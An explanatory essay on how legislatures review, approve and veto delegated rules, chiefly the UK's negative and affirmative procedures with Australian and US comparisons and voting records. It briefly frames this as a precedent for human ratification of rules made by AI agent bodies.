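# Legislative review and veto of delegated rules as a precedent for human control of rules made by AI agents

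## What delegated rules are and how a legislature can review them

A delegated rule is a rule with the force of law that an executive body writes under a power that a legislature gave it. The legislature passes a statute (the "parent Act" in British usage) that sets the main lines of a policy and lets a minister or an agency fill in the rest. People can be fined or imprisoned for breaking the resulting rule. In the UK most delegated rules are statutory instruments, in the US they are regulations, and in the European Union one important kind is the delegated act, which the European Commission, the Union's executive, adopts. The rule-maker is whoever writes the rule, and the reviewer is the body that may approve or block it, usually all or part of the legislature that delegated the power.

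Suppose that a legislature passes a Food Labels Act. Under the Act, anyone who sells packaged food must tell buyers how much added sugar it contains, and the food minister may make rules about how. The minister then makes a rule that, from 1 August, every packet must show the grams of added sugar per 100 grams of food, on the front, in type at least 3 millimetres high. Legislatures often delegate details like this. EU lawmakers, for example, gave the European Commission the power, initially for five years, to amend the annexes of the EU's food-labelling regulation as technology, science and consumers' needs change (European Commission, 2022).

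### Why legislatures delegate, and what they risk

Legislators delegate mainly because they are short of time. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Justifications for delegating legislative power* (2016) cites two lawyers, Dennis Pearce and Stephen Argument, who accept delegation where it saves parliamentary time, where the matter is too technical or detailed for a statute, and where the law has to deal with changing or uncertain situations. AGORA, an online portal about parliaments, gives the example of speed limits. Members can debate how a country should set and enforce them, but they could not debate the right speed for every kilometre of road. Statutes can also be too slow. Australia's financial regulator told the Commission that firms in its field innovate constantly and that statutes alone could not keep up. A new sweetener might likewise reach the shops long before a legislature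 found time for a bill about it.

Few people now dispute that some delegation is necessary, but they disagree about how much to allow and on what terms, because a legislature that delegates detail can end up delegating policy too. If the Food Labels Act provided only that "the minister may make rules about food labels", the minister would decide whether buyers are told about sugar at all. British parliamentarians call this skeleton legislation. They worry even more about "Henry VIII powers", which let a minister amend or repeal Acts of Parliament by delegated rule. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee argued in *Democracy Denied?* (2021) that a bill should contain the principal aspects of a policy and leave only its detailed implementation to ministers, and that governments had moved far from this principle. Researchers at the Hansard Society, which studies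 the UK Parliament, concluded in *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) that the UK system as a whole undermines the constitutional balance between executive and legislature.

Delegation also makes law-making less public. A bill goes through several stages in each chamber, where members examine it line by line and can change it. A minister can write a rule in an office, and the Australian Law Reform Commission reports the complaint that law-making by the executive is less transparent than law-making by parliament and makes lawmakers less accountable. The Commission also points out that members of parliament rely heavily on the executive to draft bills and can't read every one, so the difference shouldn't be exaggerated. Still, ministers have to defend a bill in public before it becomes law, and they often don't have to do that for a rule.

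A legislature can limit the damage by writing the power narrowly. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the power or that the minister made by the wrong procedure, but they usually cannot strike down the sugar rule for being a bad idea. The legislature can always overturn a rule by passing a new Act, but that takes up the time that delegation is meant to save. Review powers give the legislature a say over a finished rule in less time than a new Act would take.

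### Five choices in the design of review

Legislatures have no standard amount of control over delegated rules. In the UK, the amount depends on the statute that grants the power to make the rules, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of Erskine May, the standard work on parliamentary procedure. But whoever drafts a review power has to settle the same five things: what happens if nobody acts, who may block a rule, whether the reviewer can change the text, how long the reviewer has and what event starts that period, and what happens after a rule is blocked.

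The default comes first because, for most rules, nobody in the legislature will act. Under an objection window, a rule takes or keeps effect unless the reviewer acts within a set time. The minister signs the sugar rule in mid-July, puts a copy before both chambers ("lays" it, in Westminster language) on 20 July, and the rule binds shops from 1 August. If no member moves against it, it stays law, possibly without any member having read it. Under an approval requirement, a rule has no lasting effect until the reviewer votes for it. The minister lays the same text on 20 July as a draft. It does not take effect on 1 August, and shops keep using their old labels until both chambers have approved it, which may take a week or never happen. The rule's opponents therefore have to find time for a vote under an objection window, while the minister has to find it under an approval requirement.

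The UK calls the objection window the "negative procedure" and the approval requirement the "affirmative procedure". Under either one, people may or may not have to obey the rule during the review. The *Statutory Instruments Act 1946* requires some ministers to lay a draft before Parliament and wait forty days before making the rule, so the objection window closes before anyone has to comply. Urgent rules can take effect before Parliament has reviewed them. For example, a minister can sign a rule that requires shops to change their labels at once, and the rule lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days.

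Australian law has a cleverer mixture, which the Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation*, part of a guide to procedure in its lower house, describes. Most rules stand unless a chamber disallows them. But once a member has given notice of a motion to disallow a rule, the rule falls if the chamber does not deal with the motion within fifteen sitting days. This deadline is meant to stop a government from keeping its rule in force by never finding time for the debate. A government can do that in the UK House of Commons, where a debate on an objection normally depends on the government providing time.

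A legislature's silence does not have to count as consent. The US Congressional Review Act, whose text appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016), forbids courts and agencies to infer any intent of Congress from its failure to block a rule. An American sugar rule that Congress did not block within the objection period would be valid law, but Congress would not have endorsed it.

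The power to block can sit with one chamber, with both together, or with a committee. Lawyers call it a legislative veto when any of these can block executive action without passing a law. The British and Australian powers are legislative vetoes, because either chamber can block a rule alone. The Congressional Review Act does not create one, because to block a rule Congress has to enact a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Suppose the minister's party controls the lower chamber but not the upper. If one chamber is enough, the opposition can block the sugar rule in the upper chamber. If both must agree, members of the minister's own party have to vote against their minister. If a committee can do it, a few members from sugar-growing districts might be enough. The Parliament of Australia's *Parliamentary control of delegated legislation*, a comparative study of legislatures, favours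 a separate power for each chamber because a lower house under government control may be reluctant to block the government's rules. The study also recommends a non-partisan committee that reads every rule and can force a vote but cannot block a rule by itself.

When a rule needs the legislature's approval, who can block it depends on who must approve it. If both chambers must approve, as with most UK rules of this type, either can block the rule.

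Legislatures also differ in whether they can change a rule's text. Suppose members like the sugar figure but notice that type 3 millimetres high will not fit on a spice jar. In the UK, apart from a few statutory exceptions, neither chamber can amend a delegated rule, so members must either accept a rule that spice sellers cannot obey or reject sugar labelling altogether. An Australian chamber can disallow a single provision, such as the one on type size, and leave the rest in force. Under some Australian Acts, the chambers can also amend a rule when approving it, so one chamber could specify 1.5 millimetres for small jars if the other agreed.

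Witnesses to the inquiry behind the UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* disagreed about whether members should be able to amend delegated rules. Lord Hope, who spoke for the peers without a party, said that without this power many debates on the rules were "really just empty shadowboxing". The Lords committee that examines the policy of delegated rules replied that a general power to amend could defeat the purpose of saving parliamentary time, and the opposition leader in the Lords feared that members would rerun the arguments over the parent Act. Both objections have force, but without a power to amend, members can block a rule with a small fault only by rejecting the whole rule. *The Legislative Process* did not propose a power to amend. It recommended that ministers withdraw faulty rules and lay better ones, which leaves the correction to the people who made the mistake. It also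 warned that Parliament does little more than rubber-stamp rules when it cannot amend them and there is no real risk of defeat, and members of the UK Parliament almost never use their power to block.

Some UK statutes get round the difficulty by adding a stage. The minister publishes a proposal, members comment on it, and the minister then lays a revised draft for the vote. Members still cannot write the rule, but they can object to details while these are easy for the minister to change.

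A review power can fail because of its time limits. In the UK the window is normally forty days from the day the minister lays the rule, excluding any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (between sessions) or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. Suppose the minister lays the sugar rule on 20 July, and both Houses rise for the summer at the end of 22 July and return on 1 September. Three days count in July, counting resumes on 1 September, and the fortieth day is 7 October. By then the rule has bound shops for more than two months. In Australia a member has fifteen sitting days after a rule comes before the chamber to give notice of a motion to disallow it, and the chamber has up to fifteen more to decide. Only sitting days count, so months can go by, as the Parliament of Australia guide warns. Counting only sitting days protects legislators' time for review,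 but it leaves the public unsure for longer whether the rule will last.

When the review period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts when the rule-maker hands the rule to the reviewer, the rule-maker could delay review by not handing it over. Under Australian law, therefore, a rule that does not reach each chamber within six sitting days of registration ceases to have effect. For a "major" rule, broadly one with an annual effect on the economy of 100 million dollars or more, the Congressional Review Act normally imposes a wait of sixty days from publication or from the day Congress receives the rule, whichever is later. If both happened on 20 July, a major sugar rule could not bind anyone before 18 September. None of these periods gets longer when the reviewer is busy, so a forty-day period is the same whether the minister has laid one rule or two hundred.

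An approval requirement needs no such time limit if the rule stays a draft until the legislature approves it. Delay hurts the minister, who wants the rule, so the legislature can take as long as it likes. This protects strongly against bad rules, but it can also hold up good rules that nobody has time to discuss.

Legal systems differ on what happens to actions already taken under a blocked rule. Suppose that an inspector fines a shop in August for breaking the sugar rule, and the upper chamber blocks the rule on 10 September. Under the UK statute, the block doesn't affect anything already done under the rule, so the fine stands. In Australia the rule ceases to have effect at once, and an older rule that it replaced may take effect again, according to the government's Federal Register of Legislation. Under the Congressional Review Act, the rule is treated as though it had never taken effect,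 so the shop would have a good argument for a refund. None of these systems can restore what manufacturers spent on new labels. The Parliament of Australia study cites this sort of confusion as a drawback of blocking rules already in force, and recommends that rules not take effect until the period for blocking them has ended, wherever the delay would do no harm. If the chamber had instead refused a draft under an approval requirement, there would have been no fine and no wasted labels.

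A British minister whose sugar rule was blocked could lawfully make the same rule the next day. The peers in the UK Parliament inquiry thought this freedom was a reason to worry less about defeats, since a minister can listen and return with a better rule. But a minister can also return with the same one, so other systems have a reissue bar, a ban on remaking a blocked rule or making one substantially like it. In Australia the bar lasts six months unless the chamber lifts it sooner. In the US it has no end date, and only a new law can lift it. An American agency that lost its sugar rule over the type size would have to work out how different a second attempt must be.

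Anyone who wants people to keep control of rules written by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction) has to make the same five choices. An agent body is a group of AI agents that adopts rules binding on its members or on other agents, and agents already write such rules in experiments. Ratification is a human decision that gives an agent-made rule force or lets it stay in force. The first choice is the default, which is whether a rule stands until a human objects or waits until a human approves it. If an agent body writes rules faster than people can read them, an objection window will let unread rules govern what the agents do. An approval requirement will leave a growing number of rules without force, unless the people in charge start approving them unread. Legislators have long faced a version of this problem. They delegated rule-writing because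 they lacked time for it, and the same lack of time limits their review of the rules.

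## United Kingdom: rules that take effect unless Parliament objects

Most delegated rules in the UK become law under the negative procedure, which gives Parliament a limited time to object (section 5 of the *Statutory Instruments Act 1946*). Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, counted 904 signed rules that ministers laid before Parliament under this procedure in the 2019–21 session, 65% of everything they laid. Sessions usually last about a year, but this one lasted sixteen months. The House of Commons annulled none of these rules and has not annulled any since 1979.

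### From signature to annulment

The minister signs the instrument, or "makes" it in the language of the Act, and it is law from that day and can bind people at once. By convention, ministers lay it at least 21 calendar days before it takes effect, so that members have some chance to reject it first. Ministers mostly keep to this. *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) found 17 breaches among 291 instruments in the session that began in November 2023. In the same session, ministers laid two instruments after they had come into force, both about a bid for the Telegraph newspapers. A government that does this has to notify the Speakers of both Houses and explain the urgency.

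When MPs talk of laying an instrument "on the table of the House", they mean leaving a copy with a Commons office, according to the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. The committee is drawn from both Houses and checks the legal quality of instruments. Most instruments also go to the Lords, but those on tax and public spending usually go to the Commons alone.

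An MP who wants to stop the rule has to table a motion to annul it, called a prayer, within forty days of its being laid before Parliament. The name comes from the motion's traditional wording, which asks that "an humble Address" be presented to the King, praying that he annul the instrument. In the Commons a prayer takes the form of an Early Day Motion, for which the House reserves no debating time. The government decides whether, when and where to hold a debate. Its opponents can secure one without its agreement only on an Opposition Day, when an opposition party chooses the subject, and they have few of those.

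If the government grants a debate, it may hold it in the chamber, where MPs vote on the prayer (the motion to annul). Or it may send the instrument to a Delegated Legislation Committee of 16 to 18 MPs, whom the party managers in effect choose. The committee votes only on a motion that it "has considered" the instrument. Fowler (2023) points out in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* that an MP who opposes the rule must therefore vote to deny having considered it. Winning that vote would not annul the rule. Academic members of the Study of Parliament Group (1996) told an inquiry on delegated rules that a government defeat in committee leads to no further scrutiny and does not oblige the minister to reconsider.

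If either House passes a prayer within the forty days, the government must revoke the instrument by Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice.

After the forty days, MPs can still table a motion against the rule, but it has to say "revoke" instead of "annul". Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, call the effect of passing such a motion untested. Ministers might argue that the law no longer obliged them to act, though they would find that position hard to defend politically. The UK Parliament's *Non-fatal motion (prayer) to object to the instrument tabled*, from Parliament's data service, is more definite and describes a late motion as one that can only object to a rule and cannot stop it. For example, opponents of the sugar rule might table a prayer on 1 September and be offered a debate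 on 12 October, five days after the window closed. Even if they won the vote, shops might still have to print the grams of sugar.

### The record since 1946

The Commons has annulled six negative instruments under the 1946 Act: four in 1951, one in 1953 and the last in 1979. Labour governed for most of 1951 with a majority of a handful of seats, so it could lose a vote if a few of its members stayed away. The Conservatives won a comfortable majority in May 1979, but that October the Commons annulled an order that lifted the maximum retail prices of paraffin, then a common heating fuel. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, the minister John MacGregor told MPs that year that this was the only motion to annul the House had agreed to since 1979. By his figures, Parliament's committees on statutory instruments had considered 8,632 negative instruments over the eleven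 sessions from 1979–80 to 1989–90. The Commons also rejected a set of changes to the immigration rules in December 1982. A government with a majority can therefore lose such a vote, but this happened only twice in more than a decade.

The House of Commons' *Sessional Returns* for 2016–17 list 537 negative instruments, including 52 reports and other papers that go through the same procedure. MPs tabled motions to annul, known as prayers, against 21 and considered none in the chamber. The UK Parliament's official list, *Made negative Motion (prayer) to stop the instrument being law tabled*, has 82 Commons prayers from July 2017 to July 2025.

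| Session | Negative instruments laid | Instruments with a prayer against them | Debated in the Commons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 537 | 21 | 5, all in committee | House of Commons |
| 2019–21 | 904 | 13 | 8, five of them after the forty days | Vangimalla and West |
| 2023–24, to 8 May 2024 | 270 or 291 | 7 | no count | England; UK Parliament |
| 2024–26 | no separate count (1,324 instruments of all kinds examined) | 11 | no count | Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments; UK Parliament |

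England's dashboard gives two figures for signed negative instruments in 2023–24, 270 and 291, but the difference matters little here. MPs objected to about 4% of the instruments in 2016–17 and a little over 1% in 2019–21. The Commons annulled none of them in any of these sessions.

Most of the recent figures come from the Hansard Society, which campaigns for reform and where Fox, Fowler, Vangimalla, West and England worked when they wrote. Its counts match Parliament's own list where the two overlap. For 2019–21, Fox and Fowler report 15 prayers against 13 instruments, and the official list contains the same motions and instruments.

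### Why the Commons almost never annuls a rule

Ministers control the Commons timetable. Standing Order No. 14 gives government business precedence at every sitting, with some listed exceptions, and prayers (MPs' motions to annul an instrument) are not among them. In the 2019–21 session, eight of the 13 instruments that MPs prayed against were debated. Governments have claimed that they always find time for prayers from the Leader of the Opposition, but Keir Starmer, who held that post for part of the session, got debates on only seven of the 11 instruments he prayed against. The opposition's access to debates rests on convention alone, as the Study of Parliament Group noted in 1996.

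Other MPs rarely get a debate. UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, the official guidance, says a backbencher's prayer is unlikely to be debated unless many other MPs sign it. Even many signatures may not be enough. In early 2023, 52 MPs from five parties signed a motion against a negative instrument that ministers had used to block a Scottish bill on gender recognition. Twenty MPs from two parties, including the leader of the Democratic Unionists, signed a motion against another instrument, on trade controls between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The Commons had debated neither instrument when the periods for objecting ended in early March 2023. Fowler found only one case between December 2019 and March 2023 in which MPs debated such a motion without the Leader of the Opposition's signature.

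Peers who object to an instrument can usually get a debate, because the government does not control time in the Lords as it does in the Commons. They debated a prayer against the Northern Ireland instrument for almost two hours. In 2019–21 they debated motions on 16 negative instruments, twice the Commons figure. The Lords almost never use their power to reject a rule, but they can make a minister answer for it. The contrast between the Houses is probably the best evidence that the timetable matters, because both consider the same instruments under the same Act.

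Because the government controls Commons time, it can also let the forty days run out before a debate. In 2019–21 five of the eight Commons debates took place after the window had closed, three of them in the last week of the session. MPs prayed against coronavirus travel rules on 9 March 2021, but by 19 April they had to table a late motion instead. Parliament's list has twelve late motions from 2018 to 2025. Four of them lapsed under Commons practice because the session ended before they were decided. The latest, against rules on vehicle approval, lapsed on 29 April 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Non-fatal motion (prayer) to object to the instrument lapsed*. An Australian government could not save a rule by delaying in this way.

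Fox and Fowler argue that this frustrates the 1946 Act, since Parliament can hardly have meant either House's power to depend on a minister's whim. They also point out that the standing order allows ministers to put their own business first but does not require it. That reading seems right, and it means ministers could fix much of the problem by scheduling debates promptly, without any change in the law.

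A government with a majority will usually win the vote in any case. The Study of Parliament Group called a defeat on the floor of the House "extremely unlikely", and the four annulments of 1951 fit that view. But a majority can't fully explain why annulments are so rare. From 2017 to 2019 the Conservatives had no majority and needed the Democratic Unionists to win votes. MPs tabled 34 prayers in that session, far more than in any later one, and still annulled nothing. When ministers decide which prayers come to a vote, a government with weak support can avoid votes it might lose.

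The lack of a power to amend also discourages MPs from scrutinising the rules. The Study of Parliament Group ranked it among the system's three main problems, because members who must accept or reject a whole text have little reason to study its details. The Group's evidence was partly anecdotal (it reported that few MPs who took part in the debates found them satisfactory), but the incentive is easy to see. The Group did not want to give MPs a direct power to amend, because Parliament had given the power to make these rules to ministers. It suggested that committees propose amendments and that the government either accept them or face a debate.

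The volume of rules also matters. In 2019–21 ministers laid more than four negative instruments for every day that the Commons sat, and no Commons committee judges the policy of them all. Interested parties sent more than 40 pages of comments on the Northern Ireland instrument to a Lords committee because the Commons had no body to receive them. Volume probably explains why MPs never notice most rules, but not why they get no debate on the few they do notice. The median Commons debate on a negative instrument in 2019–21 lasted 70 minutes. At that length, debating all 13 of the instruments that MPs objected to would have taken about fifteen hours, in a session of just over 200 sitting days.

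The evidence on political reward is more indirect. Vangimalla and West measured the length of every debate on delegated rules in 2019–21. In the Commons, the median debate lasted 70 minutes for negative instruments and 20 minutes for affirmative instruments, which get a debate whether or not anyone wants one. In the Lords, the medians were 76 and 46 minutes. The shortest Commons debate on a negative instrument lasted about 25 minutes, while 37 debates on affirmative instruments lasted ten minutes or less. Vangimalla and West suggest that members may scrutinise rules better when they have chosen which ones to debate, although they call debate length a blunt measure. The sample is also biased, because the few prayers that reach a debate mostly come from the Leader of the Opposition and concern matters that the parties already want to fight over.

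The figures suggest that MPs will turn up and argue when they expect something to come of it. They can rarely expect anything from a prayer, which will probably not reach a debate and cannot improve the text. The Commons also has no milder motion like the one peers can use to "regret" an instrument while leaving it in force. In January 2022 peers debated such a motion about bailiffs' fees, and criticised the minister's rules for not dealing with seven years of alleged overcharging. MPs with a grievance therefore raise it in other ways. They got an emergency debate on the Scottish bill almost as soon as the government announced its decision, and an MP unhappy about a new development corporation in Middlesbrough secured a debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. Those debates may serve an MP's constituents quite well, but neither could have stopped an instrument, and neither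 required anyone to go through its text.

### Rules that ministers take back themselves

Ministers sometimes withdraw a negative instrument without any vote, though the counts are incomplete. In 2016–17 they withdrew one signed negative instrument and one draft, out of the 537. In 2023–24, up to early May, they withdrew seven of the 459 instruments of all kinds that they had laid, and laid six of the seven again, which suggests they were mostly correcting instruments rather than abandoning them.

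The UK Parliament's *Made negative Instrument stops being law* lists 27 signed instruments that ceased to be law between 2018 and 2024, but does not give the reasons. Only one of them appears in the list of Commons prayers (motions to annul an instrument). MPs prayed against regulations on student support on 8 February 2018, the regulations ceased to be law on 28 March, and by 18 April MPs were praying against a "No. 2" version. The dates are consistent with a minister giving way to MPs and then trying again, or with a minister fixing a technical fault. A Commons prayer cannot have caused the other 26 to stop being law, although pressure from peers or from outside Parliament might have.

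### Proposals for reform

The Hansard Society's 2023 working paper proposes that current members of Parliament decide how much scrutiny a rule gets when it arrives. At present the parent Act fixes this, often long before anyone has written the rule. In the 2023–24 session, ministers used powers from 221 Acts, the oldest passed in 1939. Under the proposal, a joint committee of both Houses, with specialist staff, would sort every instrument into those that need no further attention and those that need scrutiny and a vote of approval. In the Commons, those needing scrutiny would go to permanent committees, each covering a group of government departments. These committees could question ministers, take outside comments and debate the instrument on a motion that MPs can amend. Urgent rules would have a separate procedure.

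This would deal with several of the causes at once. Any rule the sifting committee picked out would need approval, so ministers could no longer win by delay. The government would keep its majority and ministers would still win most votes, so the gain would probably come more from better drafting and awkward questions in committee than from annulments.

There is some evidence that committees can have this effect. In the mid-1990s Parliament used a special procedure for deregulation orders, in which committees of both Houses examined a proposal before the minister laid the final draft. When the government proposed to let discos charge for admission on Sundays, both committees reported against the proposal in that form. The Study of Parliament Group could see no sign that the minister would persist, although the Home Office had wanted the change in place by Christmas 1995. This was only one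 order, but the Group was impressed enough to recommend a sifting committee for all statutory instruments. It foresaw a difficulty that still exists, which is that the opposition might not want a committee with a government majority to take over its customary power to force a debate. The Group also doubted that enough MPs would volunteer to serve on the new committees.

Defenders of the current procedure have a reasonable case. Most negative instruments are administrative, MPs object to very few, and even Vangimalla and West accept that the procedure "has its place" and that not every rule needs a debate. Ministers maintain that the existing safeguards are sufficient, and defenders add that Parliament gave ministers these powers deliberately when it passed the parent Acts. Fowler answers that Parliament was just as deliberate in 1946 when it gave each House the power to overturn negative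 instruments. Her answer seems the stronger for the handful of rules that MPs contest, but the defenders are probably right that more debate on the hundreds of others would waste time, as the Society largely concedes in its sifting plan.

Reform had made little progress by the autumn of 2026. In evidence to the Commons Modernisation Committee, the Hansard Society reported that earlier proposals, including the Procedure Committee's plan to sift all instruments, had "largely stalled". It said the Procedure Committee lacked the political capital to engage the leadership of either main party. Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a private member's bill to allow conditional amendment of statutory instruments. The bill passed the Lords in June 2025 and had its first reading in the Commons on 16 July. Westminster Brief's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, a tracking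 page, shows no activity after that date. The session ended in the spring of 2026, and private members' bills lapse at the end of a session.

Hansard's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026) records that in April 2026 a committee of peers recommended an additional House of Lords sitting on Tuesday mornings, for up to three hours, only for delegated rules. That would give more time to the House whose members can already get debates on these rules.

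## United Kingdom: rules that need Parliament's approval

Ministers can avoid a vote on a negative instrument by not making time for one, but an affirmative instrument never takes lasting effect without a vote. In the 2014–15 session ministers laid 267 affirmative instruments and 979 negative ones, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Delegated Legislation and Parliament* (2016). Some Acts require approval only the first time a minister uses a power, so a later rule under the same power could change far more and get much less attention.

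### From draft to signature

The minister lays an unsigned draft before Parliament. In the Commons, a Delegated Legislation Committee usually debates it for up to 90 minutes. The committee's members change with every meeting, and other MPs may speak but not vote. As with a negative instrument, the committee votes only on whether it has considered the draft. The whole House then votes on whether to approve it, generally without further debate.

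Peers debate the draft in the main chamber or in Grand Committee, which meets elsewhere. Grand Committee cannot take decisions, so a debate there has to be followed by a vote in the chamber. Once both Houses have approved the draft, the minister can sign it into law. If either refuses, the minister can't sign that draft but may lay another.

Approval takes weeks even when nobody objects. Peers approved one set of infrastructure planning rules 36 days after the minister laid them (Hansard, *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). Regulations that Lord Hendy proposed took 55 days (Hansard, 2026), and two others took 41 and 42 days (Hansard, 11 March; Hansard, 28 April). By convention, a minister who used the negative procedure could have had the same rules in force after 21 days.

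A disputed draft need not take much longer. In November 2025 ministers laid draft regulations to widen the offence of interfering with key national infrastructure, which can apply to protesters. MPs approved them by 301 votes to 110 on 14 January 2026 (Hansard, *Public Order*, 2026), and peers approved them on 4 February, 69 days after ministers laid them.

### Rules in force before the vote

Under the "made affirmative" procedure, a minister can sign an urgent rule and then seek Parliament's approval before a deadline. The rule can bind people before the minister presents it to Parliament. In a rarer type, according to UK Parliament's *Made affirmative Non-fatal motion to object to the instrument withdrawn*, the signed rule has no effect until Parliament approves it.

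Ministers used the first type during the Covid-19 pandemic. The health secretary signed the rules for England's first lockdown on 26 March 2020, and they applied from that day. Parliament was in recess until 21 April, and the recess did not count towards the 28-day limit. The Commons debated and approved the rules on 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. MPs who disliked one restriction could only vote to keep the whole lockdown or end it immediately.

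The vote therefore came too late to protect anyone from a bad rule in its first weeks. But the deadline put pressure on the government, because a delay like the one that kept the coronavirus travel rules from being annulled in 2021 would have ended the lockdown rules.

### How often Parliament refuses

The Commons has hardly ever refused its approval. Hansard (2002) contains a government list, possibly incomplete, of the instruments that either House had rejected since 1945. In November 1969 MPs rejected four drafts on constituency boundaries, as the government itself had proposed. In July 1978 a Labour government without a majority lost a vote on a new scheme for dock workers. Albert Booth, the employment secretary, had argued in Hansard's *Dock Labour Scheme* that the National Dock Labour Board needed the scheme to carry out duties the House had already agreed to. In July 1996 MPs rejected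 a draft railway order brought under a special procedure in the Transport and Works Act 1992. The Constitution Committee omits that vote and dates the last Commons rejection of any instrument to the paraffin annulment of 1979.

(The government's list also includes four annulments from 1970 to 1977, so the Commons has annulled at least ten instruments since 1946, not six.)

The Lords have refused five affirmative instruments, on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia in 1968, election expenses in London in 2000, casinos in 2007, legal aid in 2012 and tax credits in 2015, though some peers deny that the last was a refusal. The Lords have annulled one negative instrument, which set rules for the same London elections, on the day they refused the expenses instrument.

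Nobody has kept a full count of affirmative instruments, so any refusal rate is an estimate. The Constitution Committee reports 17 rejections across both Houses among nearly 170,000 instruments over 65 years, but neither House had the power to reject many of these instruments. A fairer estimate uses the roughly 23,000 instruments laid before Parliament between 1997 and early 2016. If a fifth of them were affirmative, as in 2014–15, Parliament refused about one affirmative instrument in 1,200 and annulled about one negative instrument in 18,000.

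Requiring approval may make refusal more likely, but refusal is very rare to begin with, and the evidence comes from only five votes, all in the Lords. Acts also tend to require approval for the more important rules, which would attract more opposition under any procedure. There is no sign in the Commons figures that requiring approval changes the result. A government that can defeat a motion to annul a rule can also win a vote to approve it.

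No party has a majority in the House of Lords, so governments could easily lose there, but most peers think an unelected House should rarely overrule ministers who have the support of the Commons. A joint committee of both Houses concluded in 2006 that the Lords should not regularly reject instruments but could do so in exceptional circumstances. In the decade or so to 2015, peers considered more than 2,000 motions on delegated rules and rejected two instruments.

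Refusing an order can also backfire, as peers found over legal aid. In December 2012 they rejected a draft order that would have provided legal aid in some welfare cases, because they thought it fell short of what ministers had promised. The vote was 201 to 191, according to Legal Action Group, a charity that campaigns for access to justice. Five weeks later the minister, Lord McNally, confirmed that people in those cases would now get no legal aid under the Act (Hansard, *Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012*, 2013). The 1968 refusal had little effect because the government laid the sanctions order again and the Lords agreed to it (Hansard, 1984).

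### The tax credits vote of 2015

Tax credits topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and of families with children. In September 2015 the Commons approved draft regulations that would cut spending on them by £4.4 billion. On 26 October the House of Lords voted down a Liberal Democrat amendment to reject the draft outright. It then agreed to a motion declining to consider the draft until the government proposed full protection for existing low-income claimants for at least three years and responded to an analysis by the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

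Peers disagreed about how to describe the vote. Baroness Hollis, who moved one of the successful amendments, called it a delay and not a fatal motion, which would block an instrument. Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative Leader of the Lords, said that the House had taken the order "hostage". Both descriptions fit, since the government could have met the peers' conditions and returned for a vote. Instead it postponed the cuts and later abandoned them. Parliament normally cannot amend such instruments, but peers came close to doing so by naming the changes that would win their consent.

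Ministers also complained that the Lords had interfered in public spending, which by long-standing convention belongs to the Commons. Lord Mackay, a former Lord Chancellor, agreed. Meg Russell, who directs the Constitution Unit at University College London, told MPs that no clear convention of this kind had ever covered delegated rules. The law seems to support her view. A little over 10% of the instruments that ministers lay go to the Commons alone because their parent Acts require it, but the Act behind the tax credit rules gave the Lords a vote.

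The day after the defeat, the government asked Lord Strathclyde to review the Lords' powers. His *Strathclyde Review* (2015), published that December, described the convention against rejecting instruments as so flexible that it was "barely a convention at all". He offered three options: end the Lords' role in delegated rules, have the Lords restrict their own use of the veto, or let the Commons override a refusal by voting again. He recommended the third.

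The Constitution Committee replied that the government had asked Lord Strathclyde the wrong question. In its view, the serious imbalance was between Parliament and ministers, not between the two Houses. If the Lords lost their veto, ministers would have a reason to put more policy into delegated rules, and officials drafting them would have less reason to consider what peers might object to. The committee also noted that the government could have laid the tax credit rules before Parliament again.

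The case against letting the Commons override the Lords is a good one, because an override would have left the final decision with a House that had not refused an ordinary draft rule since 1978. In December 2016 ministers called Lord Strathclyde's analysis "compelling" but had no plans to legislate, according to Hansard (2016), and the Lords kept their veto.

### Fatal motions since 2023

Peers have continued to table fatal motions, without success. UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law tabled (House of Lords)* lists 16 such motions against 14 drafts between December 2018 and January 2026. The House had decided nine of them by July 2025, and UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law rejected (House of Lords)* shows that all nine failed. A tenth failed in February 2026.

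| Subject of the draft rule | Fatal motion tabled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in direct payments to farmers | 7 March 2023 | Lost, 28 March 2023 |
| Windsor Framework (trade rules for Northern Ireland) | 29 March 2023 | Lost the same day |
| Police powers over disruptive protests | 22 May 2023 | Lost, 13 June 2023 |
| Regulation of anaesthesia and physician associates | 6 February 2024 | No decision listed |
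| Further cuts in farm payments | 12 April 2025 | Lost, 30 April 2025 |
| Foreign states' stakes in newspapers | 20 May and 4 June 2025 | Lost, 22 July 2025 |
| Northern Ireland Troubles legacy law | 11 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | No decision listed |
| Protests at key infrastructure | 15 January 2026 | Lost 62–295, 4 February 2026 |

The official list omits, for example, the fatal motions that the Green peer Natalie Bennett tabled against rules on minimum service during strikes. Peers were due to debate the motions on 6 December 2023. *Our right to strike and the Lords right to block* (2023), a post by her colleague Jenny Jones, defended the motions partly on the ground that a Lords committee had called the parent bill a skeleton. The rules still took effect that December.

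Peers are readier to criticise a rule when they don't have to block it. On 23 June 2026 they voted 61 to 60 to add words of regret to the motion approving the government's carbon budget, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). On 3 September they voted 41 to 29 to do the same for rules on a nature restoration levy, according to UK Parliament's *Nature Restoration Levy Regulations 2026* (2026). Both votes count as government defeats. Far more peers, 357, voted on the fatal motion on protests.

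### What a guaranteed debate is worth

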